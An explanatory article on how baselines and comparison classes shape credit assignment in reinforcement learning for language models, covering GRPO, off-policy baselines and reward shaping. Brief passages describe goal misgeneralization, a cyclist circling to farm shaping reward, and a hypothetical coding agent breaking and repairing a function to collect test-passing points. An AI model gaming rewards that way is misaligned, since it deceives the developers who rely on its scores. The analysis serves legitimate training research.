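# Choosing the comparison class when assigning credit to AI behavior

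## What an action is judged against

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score for how well it did, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Researchers long used it mainly for games and control problems, but developers now also use it on the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

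Training methods rarely adjust a system based on an action's score alone. A score of 0.6 is good on a problem where the system usually gets 0.2 but bad on one where it usually gets 0.9. Most current methods therefore first subtract a baseline, such as the system's average score or the result that would have followed if one agent had done nothing. The remainder is the action's credit. An action's comparison class is the set of actions, outcomes or expectations against which a training method judges it. Two methods with different comparison classes can adjust a system in opposite directions even if they agree on every score.

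Working out how much credit each action should get is called the credit assignment problem, and it is harder for long tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an average problem from the AIME mathematics competition. All of that text gets one verdict at the end, right or wrong. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If a failed attempt gets a single penalty as a whole, a wrong step in the third turn is penalized no more than any of the dozens of sound steps after it.

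### Policy, reward and the update

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. The reward is the number the system receives after it acts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off more or less at random. After many episodes it settles on a sensible rule, such as heating below 70°F and not above.

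For a language model, the situation is the prompt, and in the standard setup the action is the complete answer, which gets one reward. On a math problem, the reward can come from a program that checks the result. No such program exists for advice, so developers use a reward model, a second network trained on human or AI judgments to score each answer.

Policy-gradient methods do the adjusting. They sample an action from the policy, then change the network so that this action becomes more or less probable, in proportion to its credit:

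change in θ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more probable. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets the size of the step, and r is the reward. The method subtracts a baseline, b, from the reward before it updates the policy. The difference, r − b, is the advantage, or how much better the action did than the baseline. Since α is positive, a positive advantage makes the action more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero leaves the parameters unchanged.

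With no baseline and rewards between 0 and 1, a sampled answer's reward never pushes its probability down. Poor answers lose probability only because better ones get a stronger push up. This works on average, but each update is noisy, and Lambert notes that the noise is greater where most rewards are either 0 or 1. The simplest remedy is to subtract an average of recent rewards. A short proof shows that subtracting a baseline does not change the average update, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled action.

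Training by imitation does not compare an answer with its alternatives. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes several training methods in one form, with a coefficient for how strongly each example counts. For ordinary fine-tuning on answers that humans selected, the coefficient is always 1, so the model is trained to copy every answer in the data, and no scores for the alternatives are needed.

### One answer in two groups

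An older way to get a baseline is to train a further network, the value function, to predict the reward. For a language model this network is typically about as large as the policy itself, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* replaced it with a simpler device, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The method samples a group, that is, several answers from the policy to the same prompt, and takes the group's mean reward as the baseline. In its original form it also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their mean:

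advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Some later variants leave out the division. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question in training, but four are enough to show what the method does. Suppose an answer that scores 0.6 is placed in two different groups.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.2, 0.4, **0.6**, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8, **0.6**, 0.9 |
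| Group mean | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, no division | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Advantage, divided by standard deviation | +1.41 | −1.63 |
| Probability of the answer after one step | 25% → 28.9% | 25% → 21.4% |

The last row assumes a toy policy that chooses among four answers with equal probability and stores one adjustable number for each. It uses the undivided advantage, a learning rate of 1, and only the update from the 0.6 answer. An advantage of +0.2 raises that answer's stored number by 0.15 and lowers the other three by 0.05 each; an advantage of −0.2 does the reverse. Without a baseline, the update from the 0.6 answer would have raised its probability from 25% to 37.8% in both groups.

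The same answer with the same score therefore gets opposite updates in the two groups. A positive advantage does not mean that an answer is good. In the first group, the answer that scored 0.6 may be a mediocre one among bad ones. In the second, the method makes an answer less likely even though a user might have been quite content with it.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the undivided version from the general formula and describes the consequences of subtracting the group mean. The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two answers out of eight are correct, those two get +0.75 each and the other six get −0.25. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to learning.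 Every part of an answer also gets the same advantage, so the decisive step in a proof gets the same credit as the filler around it.

The group mean is only an estimate of the policy's true average reward on the prompt. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) argues that the resulting error is systematic and that correct answers on hard prompts get too little credit.

Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the work done after a language model's initial training on text. Lambert describes recipes from 2026, including those for Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, in which developers use extensive reinforcement learning to train nine or more specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

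### Other places where a comparison enters

A baseline is usually an average over actual outcomes, but a training method can also compare a result with a counterfactual outcome, one that did not happen. Suppose Lambert's thermostat turns on the heater and earns its reward on a mild evening, when the room would have stayed near 70°F with or without heating. Compared with leaving the heater off, turning it on achieved nothing. Designers use such comparisons to credit one agent in a team and to penalize side effects.

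Zhang's general definition of credit is roughly the expected result with the real action minus the expected result with a declared reference action in its place, given the same starting state and the same procedure afterwards. The reference action has to be declared because different reference actions define different quantities. Suppose a research agent's web search leads to a final score of 0.9. If skipping the search would have led to 0.3, the search gets a credit of +0.6. Against a typical query that would have led to 0.8, it gets +0.1, and against an expert's query that would have led to 1.0, it gets −0.1. All three figures are valid, but they measure different things, and a developer has to choose one.

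Comparisons also shape the reward model, before any policy update. Its training data are typically pairwise labels, in which an annotator marks one of two answers to the same prompt as chosen and the other as rejected. In this basic form, the label records which answer was better but not whether either was good. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, and training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. Lambert explains that under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption, only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. *DeepSeekMath* counts this in favor of GRPO, because GRPO's baseline is also relative. A language model's behavior can therefore depend on two comparison classes: the answers that annotators saw side by side, and the group whose mean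 score served as the baseline.

An action is also judged against the expectations of the people who give the feedback. Raters praise or criticize relative to a reference point, the level of performance they consider neutral. A middling answer can earn praise if the rater expects little of the system, but the same answer may disappoint if the system has a better reputation. The reward therefore already contains an unrecorded comparison when it reaches the training algorithm.

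### Wrong updates and wrong generalization

A trained system may do something its developers did not want because training reinforced that behavior. For example, suppose a model pads some of its answers with filler. Padded answers score 0.4 on average and concise ones 0.8. A developer decides, perhaps for fairness, to compare each kind of answer only with others of the same kind. A padded answer that scores 0.5 now gets an advantage of +0.1, while a concise answer that scores 0.7 gets −0.1. The padding persists even on the training prompts, and anyone who inspects the advantages can see why.

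Misgeneralization is a different failure, in which a system learns a rule that fits the training signal but isn't the intended one, and follows that rule on new inputs. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit colored spheres in the right order. During training, a partner bot knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its reward. Training had rewarded only visits in the correct order. But "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" both did well in training, and a different baseline would probably have done little to separate them.

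*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes capability misgeneralization, in which a policy acts incompetently on unfamiliar inputs, from goal misgeneralization, in which it acts competently but pursues the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues produced the first kind when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the second kind in a game-playing agent that could still get through its levels but no longer pursued the coin it was supposed to collect. That paper describes goal misgeneralization as potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can reach worse states than an incompetent one. The spheres example supports this on a small scale, since following the wrong bot led to heavily negative reward, while doing nothing or moving at random would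 usually have led to a reward of 0 or 1.

Distinguishing wrong updates from misgeneralization is useful in practice because they need different fixes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent on a grid earned reward for collecting apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always around, kept gathering shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem without any change to the reward. To fix the padding, however, the developer has to change the comparison, because the same comparison would keep crediting padded answers even if the prompts were more varied.

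### Noise, or a different lesson

In both the padding example and the 0.6 example, a score turns into credit with a surprising sign, but the two differ over many updates. Suppose that both groups in the table came from the same policy answering the same prompt. The 0.6 answer then landed in one group or the other by chance, and without the division by the standard deviation, the opposite pushes average out to the direction that the policy's true mean would have given. In this case, the choice of comparison affects only the noise in training.

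No amount of averaging helps in the padding case, because the baseline shifts with the feature that the developer cares about. Padded and concise answers both have an average advantage of zero. Training therefore no longer favors the concise style, which scores twice as high, even though every advantage is calculated correctly. Choosing a comparison class therefore requires checking whether it changes only the noise in training or also what the system learns.

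## When subtracting a baseline changes what is learned

The proof that a baseline independent of the sampled action affects only the noise has conditions, and common training setups violate them.

### Why a baseline usually cancels

Take one situation s and average the update direction over the actions that the policy might sample:

average = Σ π(a | s) · (r(a) − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over all actions, and r(a) is the reward for action a. Multiplying out the bracket gives the average without a baseline, minus this term:

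b · Σ π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so the factor π cancels and each term of the sum becomes ∇π(a | s). These terms add up to the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so their sum is zero and the baseline drops out. Giving every action the same extra credit pushes all the probabilities up at once, but they have to sum to 1, so the pushes cancel on average.

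Suppose a policy chooses each of two actions half the time, and the actions earn rewards of 1 and 0.6. The policy stores one adjustable number per action, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the action more probable. With a learning rate of 1, sampling the better action changes its logit by 0.5 times the credit, and sampling the worse action changes that same logit by −0.5 times the credit.

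| Baseline | Push on the better action's logit when the policy samples the better action | Push on the same logit when it samples the worse action | Average push | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 1.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

The average push is +0.1 in every row. With no baseline, however, sampling the worse action pushes the better one down by 0.3. With a baseline of 0.8, the policy's average reward, sampling either action pushes the better one up by 0.1, so there is no noise.

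Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, let the baseline be random and vary with the prompt, as long as it is independent of the answer for any given prompt. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Group Policy Gradient* that in tasks with several steps, the baseline can also use everything that happened before the current action.

A baseline can use information that the policy does not receive. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained a small language model to solve Sudoku puzzles one cell at a time and gave the completed grid only to the value function. The policy earned higher training rewards than with an ordinary value function or a group mean. The completed grid does not depend on the policy's next move, so giving it to the value function could help only by reducing noise.

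The same reasoning applies to tasks with several turns. Mishra and colleagues warn that GRPO's estimate of each turn's advantage becomes increasingly biased because its baseline estimates the value of the starting point, not of the current state. This bias makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average, because neither the starting value nor the rewards already collected depend on the current action.

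### Leave-one-out and the group mean

The leave-one-out baseline for an answer is the mean reward of the other answers in its group. It satisfies the condition exactly, because the policy samples those answers independently. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, so it depends on the sampled answer and the proof does not directly apply.

The difference turns out to be harmless. Take a group of K answers, and let r be one answer's reward and b its leave-one-out baseline. The rewards in the group add up to r + (K − 1)b, so the group mean m is that sum divided by K. Subtracting it from r gives

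r − m = (K − 1)/K · (r − b)

In the earlier group with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, the answer that scored 0.6 has a leave-one-out baseline of 0.333 and an advantage of 0.267. Its advantage against the group mean is 0.2, which is three quarters as large. This ratio is the same for every answer in the group, so using the group mean makes the update smaller without changing its direction, and a higher learning rate makes up for the difference. Han and Hu therefore consider the two methods equivalent in practice.

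The factor is 1/2 for groups of two and 63/64 for groups of 64. If a developer mixes group sizes, the group mean gives less weight to prompts with small groups. The equivalence also assumes that each answer's reward depends only on that answer and that the method does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

### Early commitment

The proof covers the average of a single update, but training consists of many updates, and each one changes which actions the policy samples next. In the table, baselines of 0 and 1.6 have the same average push and the same spread. But with a baseline of 0, whichever action the policy samples becomes more probable, so the policy tends to repeat it, whereas with a baseline of 1.6 the sampled action becomes less probable and the policy tries the other one more often.

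*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls the first pattern committal and the second non-committal. It studies both in bandits, tasks with a single situation and several actions, or arms, to choose from. In one experiment the arms gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline was −1, so even the zero-reward arm received a credit of +1. In 100 training runs at each of three step sizes, the policy got stuck on that arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

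Noise does not explain the failures. In a bandit with payoffs of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues compared two baselines, one above and one equally far below the least noisy baseline, so the updates were equally noisy. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, but some with the lower one settled on the 0.7 arm. Even the least noisy baseline sometimes led to the wrong arm. Any baseline between the best and second-best payoffs, such as 0.8 in the table, avoids the problem because every sample then makes the best arm more probable.

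A similar pattern appeared in a simulated building with four rooms, where goals worth 0.3 and 0.6 were closer to the start than the goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Agents with higher baselines got higher returns, but they kept some randomness and did not fully reach the best policy.

These experiments used natural policy gradient, a variant that, for policies like these, divides an action's credit by its probability and so takes very large steps on rare actions. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that with positive rewards and no baseline, this variant has a positive probability of sampling inferior actions forever. With the policy's current average reward as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, it reaches the best action with probability 1. The baseline helps by making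 updates less aggressive. As a policy settles on one action, its average reward approaches that action's reward, so the action's credit shrinks toward zero. Lower variance cannot explain the benefit, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

Ordinary policy gradient is more reliable. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, in bandits, the ordinary method without a baseline eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to some policies whose actions share parameters. But finding the best action can take a long time. Chung and colleagues saw the ordinary method linger near the worse action when the baseline was negative. A developer who stops training at that point gets a policy that prefers the worse action, even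 though the average update was correct throughout.

### Data from another policy

Developers often train on answers from an older copy of the policy, because generating and scoring new answers is slow. This is off-policy training, and the source of the answers is the behavior policy, μ. The actions now appear with μ's probabilities, so the sum that vanished in the proof becomes

Σ μ(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s)

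This is generally not zero when μ and π differ, and it is the direction that makes the current policy imitate the behavior policy. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) shows that lowering the baseline by δ therefore adds δ times an ordinary imitation update. Raising the baseline pushes the current policy away from what the behavior policy did.

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy that such training converges to. Suppose a fixed dataset contains two actions equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0.6, so the behavior policy's mean reward is 0.8. Under the paper's formula, a baseline of 0 leads to a policy that chooses the better action 62.5% of the time. With a baseline of 0.5 the share is 83.3%, and with 0.7 it is 100%. With a baseline of 1.2, both actions get negative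 credit, and the policy ends up always choosing the worse action if it starts out choosing the better one less than a quarter of the time. Here the baseline determines the final policy, and more data would not change that.

Arnal and colleagues prove that any baseline below the behavior policy's mean reward yields a policy at least as good as the behavior policy, but this guarantee no longer holds at or above the mean. In their bandit with 100 arms, the mean reward was about 0.54. With baselines just below that, the final policy still used many arms, but with a baseline equal to the mean, it collapsed onto a single suboptimal arm. Forty further rounds of training, each on data from the latest policy, could not bring back the dropped arms.

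They found a similar threshold when they trained Llama 8B on competition-style math problems. A copy of the model up to 250 training steps out of date wrote eight answers per prompt, and correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. Accuracy on the training problems tended to improve as the baseline rose toward the group mean. At or above the mean, accuracy collapsed on both the training and the test problems. All seven runs with the baseline exactly at the mean collapsed, while runs with a baseline 0.1 lower were more stable.

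The collapse comes from learning too much from failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that an update against a failed answer rewards the policy for moving as far as possible from that answer. In on-policy training, this effect fades as the policy stops producing the failure, but in off-policy training the failure stays in the data and updates keep driving logits toward minus infinity. A lower baseline helps by giving failures less weight, but the policy also learns less from them.

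The evidence that this improves final performance is mixed. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compares a lowered baseline with GRPO on seven math benchmarks. The lowered baseline scored higher on average (48.4 against 46.4) and on four of the benchmarks, but lower on the other three, which are all sets of competition problems. Arnal and colleagues themselves call for larger experiments before drawing firm conclusions about language models.

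The standard correction for old data is importance sampling, which weights each answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. With exact weights, the sum in the proof is zero again and the baseline is neutral. But an answer's weight is the product of one such ratio per token, so its variance typically grows exponentially with the answer's length. Developers therefore cap or clip the ratios, and Han and Hu show that the baseline is then no longer neutral.

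In the two-action example, suppose the current policy already picks the better action 80% of the time, while the old data contain both actions equally often. The exact weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the average push on the better action's logit is 0.064 whatever the baseline. If the developer caps weights at 1.2, the push becomes 0.024 with a baseline of 0 and 0.056 with a baseline of 0.8. Han and Hu add that this also affects nominally on-policy training, because the software that generates answers and the software that updates the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

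Cao and colleagues analyze an alternative that avoids these weights. The developer adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model and uses the group mean of the penalized rewards as the baseline. At the best policy under this objective, every answer has the same penalized reward, so all advantages are zero, whichever policy generated the data. A different baseline would move the policy away from that optimum. This result is consistent with Arnal and colleagues' experiments, where training collapsed with the group mean as the baseline, because their objective had no such penalty. Cao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline slightly can still help when data are scarce, because the added imitation keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover.

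### Baselines that depend on the action

If the baseline varies with the action, it can't be factored out of the sum over actions, and training proceeds as though the reward for each action were r(a) − b(a). Suppose the better action earns 1.0 and the worse one earns 0.6, and a developer uses baselines of 0.9 and 0.3 for them. Their advantages are then +0.1 and +0.3. If each action is sampled half the time, the average gradient on the better action's logit is −0.05 instead of +0.1. Training favors the action that earns less because it exceeds its baseline by more.

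A value function that is given too much information can introduce this dependence by accident. Venkatraman and colleagues allow it to use a reference solution, or the other answers in the group and their rewards. They rule out the later tokens of the answer being judged, its reward, and any feedback on it from the program that checks answers, since all of these can depend on the token being credited. In the extreme case, a value function that is given an answer's final reward predicts it perfectly, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

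### A constant cost per step

Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step has a different effect from subtracting a baseline when episodes vary in length, though the two look similar. Suppose an agent can end an episode with 1 point after 2 steps or 3 points after 10 steps. Without the subtraction, the longer option is better. Subtracting 0.5 per step changes the totals to 0 and −2, so the shorter option is better.

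The shorter option becomes better once the penalty per step exceeds 0.25, because the longer one earns 2 more points but takes 8 more steps. If the agent can also quit immediately for a total of 0, quitting is best at a penalty of 0.6 per step, since the other two options total −0.2 and −3. A bonus per step favors longer options instead and can make stalling worthwhile.

A baseline is subtracted from the credit after the rewards are added up, and it is the same whatever the agent does next. A per-step penalty, however, adds up to a total that depends on the number of steps, which the agent controls. If every episode has the same length, the penalty lowers the score of every outcome equally and doesn't change which one scores best. If lengths vary, the penalty becomes part of the objective. A developer may want this, for example to discourage a research agent from making needless searches,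 but then the size of the penalty determines how much quality the agent should give up for speed.

### Rewards for progress

Another common baseline is the previous moment. When the goal is far away, designers often add a reward for getting closer to it, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to stay upright and ride to a goal. In early experiments, they rewarded the cyclist for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

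Training itself reinforced the wrong behavior, rather than teaching a sound rule that failed on new inputs. Suppose that on each lap the cyclist starts 100 meters from the goal, rides to within 90 meters, and returns, with a reward of 1 for each meter of progress. The cyclist earns 10 points on the approach and loses none on the retreat, so it can keep collecting points by riding more laps. If a coding agent earned a point whenever a failing test began to pass and lost none when a passing test began to fail, it could exploit the same gap by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same function.

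Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that multiplies a reward in the agent's objective once for each step of delay. With γ = 1, the agent in the bicycle example earns +10 for approaching and −10 for retreating, for a total of 0 per lap.

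The general proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounting makes the two cancel exactly. For an episode of T steps, what remains is

γ^T · Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(starting state), which no action can change. The same holds from any later state onward, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Shaping therefore works like a baseline that depends only on the state, and it doesn't change the ranking of the actions.

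The condition on final states is easy to overlook. If an episode can end at different distances from the goal and the designer leaves the potentials of those final states in place, the agent earns more for ending closer to the goal, even if the original task gave no credit for a near miss.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any shaping reward that depends on the states and action of a single move but is not potential-based, there is some environment in which every policy that is optimal with the shaping is suboptimal without it. Such a reward may still work in a particular task, depending on the task's details. Even potential-based shaping only guarantees that the best policies remain the best. It can speed up or slow down learning, and an agent that stops training early may behave differently with it than without it.

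## Judging an answer against other attempts at the same prompt

GRPO's comparison class depends on which answers the policy happens to generate. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the group produces no update, and behavior that never appears in any group can't receive credit.

### Groups without a signal

Suppose rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a policy solves a problem with probability p. A group of G answers then has identical rewards, and so no signal, with probability

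(1 − p)^G + p^G

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) illustrates this with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model was correct 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups of eight would contain only wrong answers. Three worked examples raised its success rate to 18.3%. At that rate, 80% of groups would contain both correct and wrong answers to compare.

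More elaborate credit assignment does not help if the policy never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on a task that the base model could not solve, including one that rewards progress at intermediate steps. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. The progress method estimated the value of each step from further attempts, which also failed. In a setting where the base model started with about 20% success, all four methods learned the task.

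A group of attempts that all receive the same reward can still change the policy if the developer also penalizes the policy for departing from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 math problems that a model had gotten either right on all 512 attempts or wrong on all 512. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the updates.

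It is harder to tell how much these groups hold training back. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with only wrong answers and the model's performance, but a weaker model would get only wrong answers on more problems anyway. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often each prompt contributed to an update. Prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed 2.14 times per run on average, compared with 3.13 for prompts it learned and 5.26 for easy ones. Yet 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learned prompt, so a lack of signal explains only part of the slow learning.

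A common remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards groups without a signal and samples more prompts to fill the batch. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) objects that the policy still has to write the discarded answers, so it instead predicts each prompt's difficulty beforehand and keeps the prompts of medium difficulty. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes other approaches, including one that, when all rewards are equal, derives credit from the policy's uncertainty about each token rather than from comparing outcomes.

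### Behavior the policy never samples

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied rare behavior in a text game. A player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. The key normally works 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If the lock changes 5% of the time, the hammer is the better choice after two failures with the key. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on games they had generated, so they could control how often the models had seen a player switch tools. They then applied GRPO with the undivided group mean.

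When the switch made up 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions in the generated games, the models learned it in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. At 1 in 232 or rarer, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Training even cut the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning credit.

The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. An expected count of about 35 gave a run even odds of learning the switch, 10 gave it a one-in-ten chance, and 80 a nine-in-ten chance. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training setup. Larger groups made learning less likely when the total number of attempts stayed at 102,400. Nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten with groups of 256. A second winner in a group adds little, so winners help more when they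 are spread over many groups. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had been too rare to learn before.

An action that the policy never samples can still become more likely. In one run, the policy never tried the hammer on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet the probability of switching to it there rose by 93 percentage points. Switching receives credit only when the policy samples it and succeeds, which had happened on other obstacles. Because the network shares parameters across obstacles, those updates made switching more likely on all of them.

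Researchers disagree about how far this limits large models. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, 0–1% of the problems in two math benchmarks were solvable only by the model trained with reinforcement learning. It also notes that the evidence is observational, because no earlier work had supplied the missing knowledge and tested whether reinforcement learning could then use it.

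### Whether the group mean is biased

The central result of *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* covers only groups that carry a signal, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the proof that the group mean is harmless, although the title seems to.

Suppose a policy answers a hard prompt correctly 10% of the time, and the developer samples groups of eight. The group mean is 0.1 on average, which is exactly right. But 43% of groups (0.9^8) contain no correct answer, so their mean is 0 and they produce no update. The other 57% must therefore have a higher mean:

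0.1 / 0.57 ≈ 0.176

Groups in which all eight answers are correct are too rare to affect the result. Every group with a signal has a baseline above 0.1, since one correct answer out of eight gives a mean of 0.125. With groups of 64, nearly all groups have a signal, and their average baseline is 0.1001.

On prompts with a success rate below 50%, the baseline in groups with a signal is too high on average, so correct answers get too little credit. Above 50%, it is too low on average, so wrong answers get too small a penalty. At a success rate of 90%, for example, the average baseline is 0.824 instead of 0.9. The table gives the average credit for the hard prompt.

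| Baseline | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Group mean, only groups with a signal | +0.7875 | −0.168 |
| Group mean, all groups | +0.7875 | −0.0875 |

Averaged over all groups, both kinds of answer get exactly 7/8 of the correct credit, which is the harmless factor (K − 1)/K from the comparison with the leave-one-out baseline. Wrong answers get too large a penalty in groups with a signal and no penalty in groups with only wrong answers, and the two errors offset each other. The paper states that the group mean is unbiased over all groups.

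Dynamic sampling, which discards groups without a signal and draws fresh prompts, does not make the bias harmful either. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the average update over all groups equals the share of groups with a signal times the average update over those groups. Dynamic sampling therefore makes each step larger but leaves its average direction unchanged. Resampling the same prompt until a correct answer turns up, however, gives hard prompts extra weight.

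*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* also proposes a correction that gives more weight to correct answers on prompts that are hard relative to the policy's recent success rate. Added to GRPO, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five math benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%, and that of a small Llama model from 25.7% to 27.1%. On one benchmark that the researchers split by difficulty, the gain came from the hard problems. These results support emphasizing hard prompts, but they don't show that the bias did harm, because the emphasis might help even with a perfect baseline. Versions that measured difficulty against a fixed cutoff, rather than the policy's recent success rate, still reached 47.8% to 48.1%.

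### Credit for the better failure

When rewards are 0 or 1, a wrong answer cannot score above the group mean, but with graded scores it can. Suppose four answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, where any negative score means failure. The mean is −1.75, so the last answer gets an advantage of +0.75 even though it is wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 18% of the answers in one early batch of GRPO training were failures with a positive advantage.

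They argue that training should never reinforce a failure, and replace the baseline with

b = max(0, group mean)

where 0 is the lowest score that counts as correct. The four answers now get −2, −2, −2 and −1. Once the group mean rises above 0, the method works like GRPO, and correct answers compete with each other.

To test this, Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of solutions to the same problem. The model received 1 or 0.5 points for rating the correct solution higher, depending on the margin. It lost 1 point for a tie or a narrow error and 2 for a clear error. They trained separate models on coding and math problems and tested each on both. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

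| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Math | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Math | Math | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Math | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO was about 1.5 points worse within the training domain. Outside it, CoRPO was better by 1.5 points in one case and 0.2 in the other, too small a difference to be good evidence of better generalization.

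The argument for the threshold also has a gap, because the threshold is constant while the group mean is below 0, and a constant baseline does not change the average update. Suppose a policy writes an answer worth −2 three quarters of the time and one worth −1 otherwise. The average push on the better answer's logit is +0.1875 whether the baseline is the mean, −1.75, or the threshold, 0. With the threshold, the better answer loses probability whenever the policy samples it, but on average it gains more than that when the policy samples the worse answer. Training therefore reinforces the better answer as much, on average, as it would with the mean as the baseline.

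The threshold can vary slightly, because a high-scoring answer can lift the group mean above 0. In a group of eight, raising one answer's score by 1 point raises the baseline by at most 1/8. On average, the gap in credit between two answers is therefore at least 7/8 of the gap in their scores, so the threshold can't reverse which one training favors.

The threshold can still affect the course of training. Chung and colleagues found that, in bandits, a high baseline makes a policy less likely to commit early to whatever it has sampled. Some of Garg and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Early in training, positive advantages contributed about 30% as much to CoRPO's loss as negative ones, while in GRPO the two contributed about equally. On hard coding problems, the share that the GRPO model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 87.0% midway through training to 81.7% at the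 end, while the CoRPO model's share rose from 75.6% to 80.9%.

The threshold may do harm when the data is old or the importance weights are clipped, because it sets the baseline above the group mean. Arnal and colleagues' off-policy runs collapsed when the baseline was above that mean.

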